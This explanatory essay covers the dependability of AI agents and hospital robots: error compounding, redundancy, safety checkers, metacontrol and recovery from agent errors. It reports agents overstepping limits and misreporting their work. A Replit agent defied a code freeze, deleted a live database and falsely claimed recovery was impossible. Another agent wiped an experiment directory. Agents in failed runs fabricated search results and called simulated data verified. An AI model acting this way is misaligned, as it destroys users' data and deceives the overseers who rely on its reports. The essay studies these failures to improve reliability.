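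Some of this clustering may arise because hard tasks produce many errors and easy tasks produce few. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) raises this explanation for observational results of this kind. An experiment by Sinha and colleagues rules out the explanation for one simple task. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as words arrived. Then they replaced some of each model's earlier answers with wrong ones. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when their history contained more wrong answers. Larger models were no less susceptible, but "thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer, were largely unaffected.

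Dependence between errors can make long tasks go better or worse than p^n predicts. Suppose half the shop's requests are easy and the refund agent never errs on them, while on the other half it gets 98% of steps right. Its average accuracy is 99% per step, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, not 37%, because the errors are concentrated in half the runs. If instead each error makes the next more likely, accuracy falls as the run goes on, and accuracy measured on short tasks overestimates accuracy on long ones.

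*Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes that reliability generally falls faster than it would if a long task were a series of independent short ones. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the independence formula predicts 0.758^4, or 33.0%, but the model succeeded on 22.2%. Contrary to the paper's conclusion, however, mean success across all ten models fell more slowly than predicted, from 76.3% to 50.5%, when the same formula gives about 34%.

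A better-known version of the formula had a similar history. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. The idea fitted data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew it, because a new analysis had found that the failure rate of every model fell as the task went on. That analysis gives the probability of success on a task of length t as

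S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k),

where λ sets the time scale and k = 1 would mean a constant failure rate. For AI agents k is about 0.6.

The change matters most for high reliability. If an agent succeeds on half of the tasks that would take a person ten hours, a constant failure rate implies that it would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to nine minutes. With k = 0.6, the limit is about half a minute. A different curve that fits the data slightly better gives a limit about 20 times longer than that, and Ord concludes that task lengths at 99% reliability are deeply uncertain. The formula therefore poorly predicts what a particular agent will achieve.

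Dependent errors also limit self-correction. An agent that misread the customer's request may well misread it again when it checks its work. If half its errors escape every check for this reason, and it still catches 90% of the rest, its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to only 58%.

Recovery is still valuable. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. If contaminated runs have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% of runs avoid it. These numbers are invented, but the model does not assume that errors are independent or that every error is fatal.

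### Severe failures

The formula treats all failures alike. Suppose the shop is choosing between two refund agents. Agent A succeeds in 95% of runs, but in 0.5% of runs it makes a destructive error, such as wiping the order records. Agent B succeeds in 90% of runs, and its failures are harmless. Count each success as a gain of 1, a harmless failure as 0 and a destructive error as a loss of 1,000. The average value of a run is then

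A: 0.95 − 0.005 × 1,000 = −4.05
B: 0.90

Over 1,000 runs, A completes 50 more refunds than B and wipes the records about five times. A would be the better choice only if a destructive error cancelled out the value of fewer than ten successful refunds, or if it happened less than once in 20,000 runs. Greater capability would not make A the better choice, because with the same rate of destructive errors it would still average −4 per run even if it succeeded at every refund.

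A test could easily favour A, since 100 trial runs have a 61% chance of including no destructive error. Even when one occurs, the test may not record it. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The benchmark scored the run as solved, although the directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment and weeks of computation were lost.

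Equal weight gives the wrong answer here. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use "reliability" for something close to dependability as a whole, and "safety" more narrowly, for how often and how badly an agent breaks set constraints. Their safety score is

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations),

with severity capped at 1. Agent A would score 0.995 and agent B would score 1. If the shop averaged these scores equally with the success rates, A would win by 0.97 to 0.95.

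Rabanser and colleagues avoid this result by leaving safety out of their overall score, because an average hides rare catastrophes, and by treating any decline in safety as a violation of a hard constraint. The overall score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results). But it excludes task success, so it does not weigh dependability equally against capability.

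The severity argument supports a binding limit on destructive errors, but the arithmetic alone does not quite establish one. It counts those errors very heavily, yet A still becomes acceptable if they are rare enough. There are two other reasons to fix a limit in advance. Formal rules for such trade-offs require estimates of how harmful and how frequent the worst errors are, and a shop seldom has good estimates for events it has never seen. The customers whose records A wipes may also gain nothing from its extra refunds.

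### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want, made a destructive error of this sort. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had spent nine days building an app with it. He had ordered a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's own account, given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent nevertheless ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

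It then wrote to Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state, which was false. He recovered the data anyway, Fortune (2025) reported. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post that NDTV, an Indian news outlet, reproduced, and promised a refund and an inquiry.

The agent also wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The architecture was more clearly at fault, because development work and the live app shared one database and any command the agent issued while developing could reach real records. Lemkin's warnings were only further input to the model and could not block a command.

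According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to a development database, and the published app uses a separate one. In the default setup, a mistaken deletion during development therefore cannot touch the live data, however capable the agent is. Even with this change, SaaStr considered a code freeze impossible to enforce.

The episode shows that a capable agent can make destructive errors in ordinary use. It does not show how often they happen, so it cannot be used to estimate the 0.5% in the comparison of A and B. The final loss was smaller than Lemkin first feared because a recovery function worked, although the agent had told him it would not.

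### Working without a reviewer

A person who checks an agent's output before it takes effect can stop some errors from doing harm. In the comparison above, a reviewer who stopped 90% of agent A's destructive errors would raise its average value from −4.05 to 0.45, half of B's. The reviewer would have to stop 99% of them for A to match B, and these figures exclude what the shop pays for the reviewer's time.

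Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. They say coding assistants are widely used despite imperfect reliability because programmers review the suggestions. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. This argument supports requirements that get stricter as human oversight decreases, rather than a single rank for dependability across all agents. Autonomous systems also make choices that people used to make. In 2004, Lussier and colleagues called the dependability of such systems a particular concern, notably because of the decision-making techniques they rely on.

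A person nearby can review an agent's action only if they have time to judge it before it takes effect. Lemkin was exchanging messages with the Replit agent throughout, but its commands ran before he could judge them. In the hospital, a nurse who reads the label before giving a medicine can catch the robot's error if it picks the wrong drawer. Nobody can review a collision in time, so the robot's speed limit near patients has to work without human help.

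### Adding the properties late

Dalgaard and Hallam (2009), in *Concerning a Rational System-level Design Methodology for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, argue that robots in homes and hospitals must comply with social and legal demands, and that designers cannot easily ensure this after the robot is built. They say that specialists commonly design or choose the components using the methods of their own fields, and someone integrates the parts at the end. In their experience, the resulting system often does not meet its original requirements, and in the worst case the project fails.

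This could happen to the hospital robot. Suppose the team finds, after building it, that it cannot stop in time when a patient steps out. If they lower its speed, it misses the 20-minute delivery limit. If they fit heavier brakes and a bigger battery to power them, the extra weight makes it harder to stop and more dangerous when it hits someone. At the start, they could have chosen a lighter body. They could also have changed the building or the job, since Dalgaard and Hallam's proposed method treats the environment and the task as part of the design. For example, a few markers on the walls of a bare corridor may improve the robot's navigation more than a better laser scanner would.

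Software interfaces have a similar problem. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, observe that ambiguous interfaces make autonomous agents fail where people could infer the missing context and recover. To make reliability a "first-class design objective", they want each operation to have an explicit contract that lists its inputs, outputs, side effects and ways of failing, and to allow safe retries where possible.

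Such a contract could have prevented the refund agent's duplicate payment after a slow reply. A human clerk might have checked the account before paying again. If the payment system had accepted a reference number with each refund and ignored repeated numbers, the second order would have had no effect. Adding reference numbers later means changing the payment system and every program that calls it, some of which may belong to other companies.

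These two papers give reasons and experience, but neither measures the cost of a late change. Replit is a partial counterexample, because it began to roll out separate databases within days of the deletion, though it made that decision too late to protect a customer's live data. The argument supports considering safety, robustness and fault tolerance early, and it seems strongest for physical machines and for interfaces that several organisations share. A company that controls all its own software can often correct it quickly.

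### When capability comes first

A robot must be able to find ward 6 before its deliveries there can be made reliable, and a robot that never leaves its charger is safe but does no work. Early in a project, it may therefore be sensible to find out whether the robot can do the job before buying backup motors for a design that the team may abandon. Dalgaard and Hallam criticize improvised design, but they list prototypes and repeated experiments among the essentials of a good method, because these are often the only way to get the information needed for a rational decision.

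Some uses also tolerate failure, or even benefit from variation. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but work poorly. They advise dropping or reweighting measures that don't suit the intended use. Even after losing its database, SaaStr still recommended coding agents for prototypes and non-critical applications.

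Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in dependability. A shop can send gift card requests to a clerk if its agent always fails on them, but it has no such remedy if the agent fails on different requests each time. Another objection to treating dependability separately is that a sufficiently capable agent will be dependable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues grant this for an agent that never fails. For other agents, how much reliability improves with capability has to be measured.

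These objections weaken the case for equal weight as a general rule and for making every prototype robust. They barely weaken the case for a limit, since a team can often enforce one by restricting what an unfinished agent can access. A prototype refund agent can fail repeatedly without doing harm if it works on a copy of the order database and can't send real payments. The stakes depend on that access, so calling a project an experiment does not make them low. Lemkin's app was nine days old, but the agent building it had access to real records.

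## How does a robot keep working when part of it fails?

Suppose the hospital robot carries a laser scanner, a depth camera that measures distances over a narrower field, counters on its wheels, and a gyroscope that measures how fast it turns. On the way to ward 6, the scanner's electronics lock up. The scanner still sends data ten times a second, but every scan is a copy of the last good one, taken when the corridor was empty. If the software keeps using these scans, the robot may drive into the next person who steps out of a doorway.

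A robot has to detect the error, keep it from spreading, and recover. Lussier and colleagues divide recovery into error handling, which removes wrong values from the system's state, and fault handling, which stops the fault from causing new errors.

### Detecting and containing the error

A watchdog timer is a countdown that a working component keeps restarting. If a scanner sends no scan for, say, 300 milliseconds, the countdown runs out and the software raises an alarm. This catches a dead scanner or a cut cable, but it misses a frozen scanner because the data still arrive on time.

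A plausibility check tests whether a value makes sense. For example, if the wheels have turned far enough to cover two metres but no distance in the scan has changed by even a millimetre, the scan is suspect. Real scans also contain a little noise, so several identical scans in a row are suspicious even when the robot is standing still. The check takes only a few lines of code, but a programmer has to think of it beforehand.

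The robot can also compare the scanner's distances with the depth camera's where both cover the same patch of corridor. A mismatch shows that one sensor is wrong, but not which one. Lussier and colleagues note that this kind of comparison assumes the same fault will not affect both units at once. They also list error-detecting codes, which are extra digits that reveal whether data changed on the way. These codes would not help here, because the scanner sends the old scan intact.

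All these checks run while the robot is working. The robot can run others while it is on its charger, such as comparing its measured distance to the opposite wall with the known distance. These tests find dormant faults before a round begins, but they can't detect a lock-up that happens later, halfway down a corridor.

The software may have used several bad scans by the time the alarm goes off. Containment limits how far the bad data spreads. For instance, the robot could delay its map updates until the scans they are based on have passed the plausibility check. Otherwise the empty corridor might end up in a map that the hospital's other robots use.

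### Finding the faulty part

*Enhancing fault tolerance of autonomous mobile robots* describes a way to diagnose faults in a Pioneer 3DX, a small wheeled research robot. The method uses residuals, the differences between what the robot measures and what it should measure if everything works. Residuals stay near zero when the robot has no faults, and each fault moves a particular set of them away from zero, called the fault's signature.

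The hospital robot can estimate how fast it is turning from its wheels, its gyroscope or successive laser scans. Comparing these estimates in pairs gives three residuals:

| Difference between | Frozen scanner | Faulty wheel counter | Faulty gyroscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels and gyroscope | Near zero | Large | Large |
| Wheels and scanner | Large | Large | Near zero |
| Gyroscope and scanner | Large | Near zero | Large |

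Each column is different, so the pattern identifies the failed part, but only while the robot is turning. In a straight corridor, a healthy gyroscope and a frozen scanner both indicate no turn, so the robot needs a second set of residuals for forward speed. If two parts fail together, all three differences may be large, a pattern that matches no column.

In the Pioneer study, engineers first identify the most relevant faults and describe their effects. This kind of diagnosis therefore works best for faults that engineers foresaw.

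### Recovering from the error

Lussier and colleagues distinguish three ways to handle the error itself:

- Rollback returns the system to a checkpoint, a state it saved before the error. The robot could restore its position estimate from before the lock-up.
- Rollforward finds a new state from which the system can resume, perhaps with reduced performance. The robot could stop, discard its position estimate and work out a new one from the door numbers.
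- Compensation uses redundant information that the system already has. The robot could fill in the missing distances from the depth camera.

Rollback is the most popular of these in computing, but it takes time and resources and works poorly under strict deadlines. In a robot, restoring the software also does not move the body back. If the robot has driven two metres since the checkpoint, the position restored in its software will be wrong by two metres.

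When the scanner freezes, the robot might sensibly brake at once, since someone may be standing ahead, and then re-estimate its position. It then moves on to fault handling. Having already diagnosed the fault, it isolates the scanner by ignoring its data. It then reconfigures itself to navigate with the camera, at a lower top speed because the camera covers less of the corridor, and restarts the navigation software with the new settings. Engineers call this graceful degradation because the robot loses only some of its performance and still delivers the medicines, though late.

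The robot could also switch the scanner off and on again. If the scans start changing, the scanner may be usable, but an electronic fault can easily recur. The hospital might therefore keep the lower speed limit until a technician has checked the scanner. If neither the scanner nor the camera works well enough, the robot parks against the wall and calls a porter.

### Three units and a vote

Some systems avoid the pause for diagnosis by carrying three units that compute the same value. A voter passes on any value that at least two of them agree on, so one wrong unit changes nothing. This is triple modular redundancy. Let r be the probability that one unit works throughout the mission, and assume that units fail independently and the voter never fails. All three units work with probability r³, and exactly two work with probability 3r²(1 − r), so the system works with probability

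R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³.

| One unit, r | Three units with a vote, R |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.352 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 |
| 0.99 | 0.9997 |

If three units fail independently and each works with probability r = 0.9, taking a majority vote cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 2.8%. Below r = 0.5, voting increases the chance of failure, because a majority of the units is then more likely to fail than any single unit.

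Even a good unit's reliability falls below 0.5 if it runs long enough without repair. If scanners fail at a constant rate, after 200 hours on average, the probability of success over a ten-hour shift rises from 95.1% with one scanner to 99.3% with three. Yet two of the three will have failed after about 167 hours on average (5/6 of 200), which is sooner than the average failure of a single scanner. Triple redundancy therefore suits short missions, or robots that a technician services between shifts.

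The voter's reliability also matters because every value passes through it. If the units and the voter each have a reliability of 0.99, the whole system's reliability is 0.9897, slightly less than that of one unit without a voter.

The assumption of independence causes more trouble. Three identical laser scanners may all fail to detect the same glass door, lose power from the same supply or run the same faulty driver software. Let c be the probability that a shared cause disables all three units, and s the probability that a unit survives everything else. Then

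R = (1 − c)(3s² − 2s³).

The next table holds a single unit's failure rate at 1% and varies only the share of those failures that have a common cause.

| Share of a unit's failures with a common cause | Three units fail | Improvement over one unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 34-fold |
| One tenth | 0.12% | 8-fold |
| Half | 0.51% | 2-fold |

Better scanners do not remove the problem. With units that fail only 0.1% of the time, redundancy would give a more than 300-fold improvement if failures were independent, but just under tenfold if a tenth of them had a common cause.

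If a program has a fault, three identical copies given the same input will produce the same error, and the voter that compares their outputs will pass it on. Engineers therefore have separate teams write different programs to the same specification, which is called design diversity. Powell, Arlat and colleagues, in *Tolerance of Design Faults*, describe the system that controls signals and switches at Rome's Termini station. Its three sections have separate power supplies, and different teams wrote their application programs in different languages. When one section disagrees with the other two, a hardware device cuts the power to its transmitter, and the remaining two must then agree.

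Each flight control computer on the Airbus A320 runs two differently designed programs, one to control and one to monitor, and disconnects its own output if their results differ. Another computer then takes over. Four such computers control the aircraft's pitch, and the aircraft has a limited manual backup in case all four fail.

Diversity is expensive. Powell and colleagues cite one real system in which it added 42% to 71% to the cost of development from functional specification to system testing, and another estimate of 60%. How much it improves reliability depends on how independent the programs are, and related mistakes are a main cause of failure in systems that vote. One early experiment became controversial as evidence against the method, but a later analysis of the same data found that voting made the system substantially more reliable than a single program. Powell and colleagues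 consider field data more significant than experiments or models, but little exists because such failures are rare.

### The safety bag

A cheaper protection is a checker that never works out the right action and only rejects forbidden ones. Engineers call it a safety bag. It intercepts the actions that users or other components request, and blocks those that break a fixed set of safety rules. The hospital robot's rules might include these:

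- No drawer unlocks while the wheels are turning.
- No drawer unlocks until a door marker confirms the room.
- The robot does not exceed walking pace while its scanner is out of use.

The LAAS robot architecture has a checker of this kind. At the top, a planner decides what the robot will do, and a program called OpenPRS breaks the plan into simple tasks. At the bottom, software modules operate the sensors and motors. The Request and Resource Checker, or R2C, sits between OpenPRS and these modules. It compares each request from OpenPRS with the robot's current state and with conditions that the developers set in advance, and it rejects any request that violates them. For example, if a faulty plan leads to a request to unlock a drawer while the robot is moving, R2C rejects the request, regardless of what caused the planner's mistake.

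This protection depends on the rules and the data used to check them. Suppose one rule forbids driving when an obstacle is less than a metre ahead. With the frozen scanner, the recorded state shows an empty corridor, so the checker allows the command even if an obstacle is there. A safety bag should therefore have its own sensor, or at least use only data that have passed the plausibility checks. R2C also checks requests before the motor module carries them out, so it cannot prevent the module from carrying out a valid request wrongly.

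Blocking a command can itself be dangerous. If the checker rejects the order to drive on when the robot is halfway into a lift, the robot will obstruct the doors. For such cases, the designers need to specify a safe alternative as well as a prohibition. A safety bag also doesn't help the robot deliver the medicines, so the robot still needs another way to recover.

### Two planners with different models

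A planner contains a search program and a model of the robot's world, which lists the objects, the possible actions and the constraints on them. If a hospital robot's model omits that one lift is closed at night, even a perfect search may produce a useless plan. Voting on plans would not help, because two correct planners can produce different plans for the same goal, so disagreement does not indicate an error.

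Around 2007, a team at LAAS that included Benjamin Lussier tried running two planners in turn, each with its own model. Powell and colleagues describe the design. A coordinating program called FTplan asks one planner for a plan and switches to the other when it detects an error. It has four possible means of detection:

- a watchdog timer, for a planner that takes too long
- a plan analyser, which checks a plan before the robot carries it out
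- a failure detector, which notices when an action in the plan fails
- a goal checker, which tests whether the robot has actually achieved its goals

The prototype had all of these except the plan analyser, which was a separate research problem. FTplan may return to a planner that failed earlier, since an obstacle can make a correct plan fail and a faulty model may still work in other situations. If both planners fail in a row from the same starting point, FTplan reports mission failure so that the robot can enter a safe state.

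The researchers tested the idea on simulated planetary rovers, which had to photograph rocks, send data while an orbiter was overhead and return to base. The first planner used a mature model that had already guided a real robot. The second used a new model that was deliberately different. For example, it represented positions as named places instead of coordinates. The researchers injected 28 faults into the first model, one at a time. For each fault, they ran four missions in each of four worlds and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 48 runs. They compared a rover that had only the faulty model with one that had both models.

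With the second model, the rover failed 41% fewer missions in the three easier worlds than it did with one model. A mission counted as failed if the rover missed any goal. The reduction was 29% when the hardest world was included. That world was full of long thin obstacles, and even a planner with no injected fault often found no solution there.

The two-model rover still did worse than a rover with one fault-free model. Without a plan analyser, FTplan detected a bad plan only when it failed, and by then some goals could be impossible to achieve. For example, a rover that has missed the orbiter cannot get that chance back by replanning.

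The researchers put faults only into the first model, which favored the use of diverse models. A misunderstanding shared by the people who wrote both models would affect both planners, and the test does not measure how often that happens. The 28 artificial faults also may not resemble the mistakes that developers make. The results show that a second model can save many missions when the first is wrong and the second is not.

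*Fault tolerant planning*, an article on the same approach, reports no significant effect on the robot's performance. The larger drawback is probably the work people must do to write, test and maintain a second model of the same world.

### A robot that reasons about its own parts

FTplan switches between planners without any description of the robot's other components, which metacontrol provides. An ordinary controller keeps a quantity such as speed near a target. A metacontroller sits above it and regulates the whole control system, changing its configuration when the robot can no longer do what the mission requires.

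Hernandez Corbato, Milosevic and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-control and Self-Awareness for the UX-1 Autonomous Underwater Robot*, explain the model behind this. It lists the robot's functions, the alternative designs that can perform each function, and the components that each design needs. It also records the current objectives and the design in use for each. For the hospital robot, part of the model might read:

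| Function | Design | Components needed | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect obstacles ahead | A | Laser scanner | High |
| Detect obstacles ahead | B | Depth camera | Low |

When the scanner fails, logical rules determine what else is affected. Design A needs the scanner, so it has failed too, which affects the objective of detecting obstacles. The rules mark design A as unavailable, and the metacontroller selects the best remaining design, B. The rules are general, so engineers can use them on another robot by writing a new table.

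The UX-1 is a spherical submarine built to survey flooded mines. It is half a metre across and moved by eight thrusters. It has no real-time link to an operator, so it must deal with faults by itself. The 2019 paper tried the reasoning only on hypothetical scenarios. *Functional Self-Awareness and Metacontrol for Underwater Robot Autonomy* (Aguado, Milosevic and colleagues, 2021) connected the reasoning to a realistic simulation of the submarine.

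The simulated UX-1 submarine went down a shaft, along a tunnel and back. Four thrusters drove it forwards and backwards, and the other four drove it up and down. In two of the runs, the researchers disabled a thruster on the way. The simplest remedy is to switch off the matching thruster on the opposite side, to stop the submarine veering. The metacontroller instead kept the working thruster beside the broken one at its normal force and halved the force of the two on the other side.

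| | No failure | A forward thruster fails | A vertical thruster fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission time with metacontrol | 70.2 s | 168.7 s | 88.3 s |
| Mission time with the simple remedy | – | 203.2 s | 113.1 s |
| Delay before metacontrol reacted | – | 1.81 s | 1.09 s |
| Delay before the simple remedy reacted | – | 0.91 s | 0.72 s |
| Typical distance from the planned path, with metacontrol | 0.12 m | 0.19 m | 0.23 m |

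The submarine finished every time. With metacontrol, it took 17% less time than with the simple remedy after the forward failure and 22% less after the vertical failure, but it reacted more slowly. A reaction time of nearly two seconds may be acceptable in an empty tunnel, but a hospital robot about to hit a patient can't wait that long and has to brake before it starts reasoning.

The results are single figures for each condition, with no indication of how much they vary between runs. The task was also fairly easy. Ten thruster configurations and two directions of travel gave only about 20 cases, and Aguado and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary if-then statements could have handled them. They expect that solutions made for one particular submarine would often be faster or more accurate. In favor of metacontrol, they argue that the number of cases multiplies as engineers add more kinds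 of variation, while a general reasoner needs only new entries in its model. The same reasoner had already run on a two-armed mobile robot and a wheeled one.

Metacontrol also depends on the earlier steps. Hernandez Corbato and colleagues assume that monitoring reveals the state of every component and that engineers have listed all the alternative designs. In the simulation, the reasoner received a diagnostic message identifying the failed thruster. A real thruster with weed around its propeller might not trigger such a message. If two thrusters for the same direction fail, the model has no usable design left, and the metacontroller can only report that.

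A new configuration may never have been tested on a real robot. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) describes a control loop that includes a safety check for this reason. The robot monitors itself, analyses the data, plans a change, and checks that the change is safe before carrying it out. The hospital robot, for example, could calculate whether it can stop within the distance that the depth camera covers. The paper still lists the verification of adaptive behaviour under uncertainty among the open problems for research up to 2030.

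### Eight levels of dependability

A European robotics roadmap for 2020 ranks these abilities on a scale from 0 to 7. *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy* (Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner, 2022) reproduces the scale. The examples below show what the names could mean for the hospital robot when its scanner fails.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No dependability | The robot drives on with the frozen scan |
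| 1 | Mean failure dependability | The hospital knows how long scanners last on average |
| 2 | Fails safe | The robot stops |
| 3 | Failure recovery | It restarts the scanner and continues |
| 4 | Graceful degradation | It continues slowly with the camera |
| 5 | Task dependability | It changes its route so that this delivery still succeeds |
| 6 | Mission dependability | It rearranges the day's round so that urgent medicines go first |
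| 7 | Predictive dependability | It notices the scanner deteriorating and asks for a repair |

CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, lists a call for research projects that raise dependability "to the level of graceful degradation", so level 4 was still a research goal when the call was issued. The simulated UX-1 reached something like level 4, but only for the loss of one thruster in each direction.

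A weakness of the scale is that a robot's level depends on the fault. The same robot may degrade gracefully when a scanner fails but stop when its battery does. The order of the levels is also debatable, since a robot could predict a scanner failure (level 7) without being able to continue after one (level 4).

### How often robots fail

The classic field data come from urban search and rescue robots and military robots, which work in rougher conditions than hospital robots. Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, reported that these robots ran for an average of 6 to 20 hours between failures. If failures occur at a constant rate, a robot that averages 6 hours between failures has a 19% chance of completing a ten-hour shift without failing, and one that averages 20 hours has a 61% chance.

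*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) draws on ten studies of 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle. One study covered the search of the World Trade Center ruins. In another, which followed 13 robots in regular use over two years, the mean time between failures was 8 hours and availability was below 50%. By the usual formula for availability, the average repair therefore took longer than the average period of work. Among robots in the field, the platform (the vehicle and its hardware) accounted for 42% of failures and the control system for 29%. At that time, a more reliable platform would have helped at least as much as better software.

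These figures are more than twenty years old and describe machines that people drove over rubble, so they are a poor guide to how often a modern robot fails in a hospital or which part is most likely to fail.

Some robots are driven by vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Researchers commonly score these models by the share of attempts that succeed, which can look better than the same record expressed as hours between failures. Suppose a robot completes 95% of its deliveries and makes six an hour. It then fails about once every three hours and twenty minutes, roughly twice as often as the worst average that Carlson and colleagues reported. How serious a failure is depends on whether the robot can try again by itself or has to wait for a person, so a useful record would count the two kinds separately.

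Learned control also changes which checks work. A watchdog timer does little to catch a wrong movement that a network produces on time, and a plan analyser may have no plan to examine. The LAAS checker works on requests such as "unlock drawer 3", so it would have nothing to check if a network output only joint movements. A safety bag for such a robot would need physical rules about speed, force and distance, and separate control of the drawer locks. Running three copies of the network would not replace these safeguards, because the copies would share any errors from training. A fleet running the same model has the same weakness, so a new type of door handle could stop every robot in the hospital on the same morning.

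## How does a language-model agent recover from its own errors?

Like the hospital robot, the refund agent has to detect an error, contain it and recover. Business software has long done this with retries, integrity checks and checkpoints. Wang and colleagues at Villanova University give three reasons why these methods work differently when a language model chooses the actions.

The first is that a retry may not repeat the original request. An ordinary program that gets no reply sends the same message again, which the receiving system can recognise as a duplicate, but a language model generates the request again and may word it differently. Suppose the refund agent sends the payment system the request "$80, coat arrived damaged" and, after a timeout, sends "$80, damaged coat returned". If the payment system detects duplicates by comparing the text, it treats the second request as new and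 pays again.

Stored text can also be intact but false. Suppose a customer writes that she has posted a coat back. When the conversation grows long, the model summarises it and records "coat returned". An integrity check later confirms that nobody has altered the summary, and the agent refunds the customer even though the warehouse has never received the coat.

Restoring the agent does not undo what it did to outside systems. Suppose the harness saves the agent's state at 2:00, the agent refunds $80 at 2:01, and the harness crashes at 2:02. When it restarts from the 2:00 checkpoint, the refund request is still open, so the agent pays another $80. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), the harness can always roll back what the agent has read and concluded by cutting the text, but it can reverse only some of the agent's actions in the world. Wang and colleagues cite *Safe to Resume?*, a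 security analysis of five agent frameworks by Guanlong Wu and colleagues, which demonstrated a double payment of this kind.

### Where failed runs go wrong

Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task such as answering a research question. For each run, they asked where the fault entered, whether anything in the record contradicted it, how the agents responded, and which controls could have caught it.

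Faults occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The most common kind, in 42% of runs, was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run.

In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure appeared. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

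An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the wrong state. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the same underlying belief, so they fell back into the same loop. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored run would have repeated it.

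Anthropic's Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one. Scripts checked the records' format. The researchers also compared 88 of the records with existing human labels, which mark the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude placed the fault within one step of the labelled step in 59% of these runs and after it in 11 runs. Placing the fault earlier is not necessarily a mistake, since a bad plan can precede the step that carries it out. The labels test only the position of the fault. The study reports no human check of Claude's judgements about ignored evidence, and no measure of how well human annotators would agree with each other.

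All 95 runs failed, and the annotator recorded the earliest fault that led to each failure, so the annotations could include almost no faults that the agents fully corrected. The finding that no response removed the error is therefore weak evidence of how often agents recover in general. The 72% and the 88% are more informative, because a run could fail without containing any evidence against its error.

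In 26 of 58 runs of the Magentic-One system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. This count comes from a text search of the runs, so it does not depend on the human annotation. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed a different agent for 21 of these 25 failures.

### Retrying without paying twice

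None of the 95 runs changed an outside system, so they cannot show how agents handle payments. Experiments that inject faults on purpose can.

The reference number that would have prevented the refund agent's duplicate payment is called an idempotence key. When a request repeats a key, the payment system returns the original result, so the harness can safely resend the request until it gets an answer. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well agents manage with and without such keys. In 25,930 runs, nine recent models worked with six simulated services, including billing and email, while Li injected faults such as lost replies. A ledger recorded every action that took effect, showing whether any had happened twice.

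When an action succeeded but the reply was lost, the six frontier models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked what had happened before trying again. Two weaker models repeated it in 18% of runs.

Checking whether a request succeeded doesn't prevent a duplicate if the request is still on its way. Suppose the refund agent's request times out, and the agent lists the customer's refunds, finds none and sends another. Ninety seconds later, the first request goes through as well. The frontier models made this mistake in 56% of runs, and Li proves that no amount of checking can rule it out, because the agent can't tell a lost request from a slow one until the slow payment appears. An agent that always completes the refund when the first request is lost must resend at some point. If the first request was only slow and goes through after that, the customer gets two refunds.

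The agent can avoid this problem only if it knows the longest possible delay, Δ. It can then wait until Δ + λ after the request, where λ is the time a new payment takes to appear in the list, and check the list. When every delay was 90 seconds, a harness that assumed a limit of two minutes achieved exactly one execution in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a harness that assumed a limit of an hour achieved this in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. With keys on every action, agents reached 92% in about one minute.

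The next table shows the share of runs by four of the models that had a duplicate. The guard is a small program in the harness that attaches keys automatically and checks before letting a request through again.

| Fault | Few actions accept keys | All actions accept keys | All accept keys, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply lost after the action succeeded | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Server reports an error although the action succeeded | 21% | 6% | 0% |
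| Request still on its way | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Only half of a batch carried out | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Network delivers the request twice | 74% | 7% | 0% |

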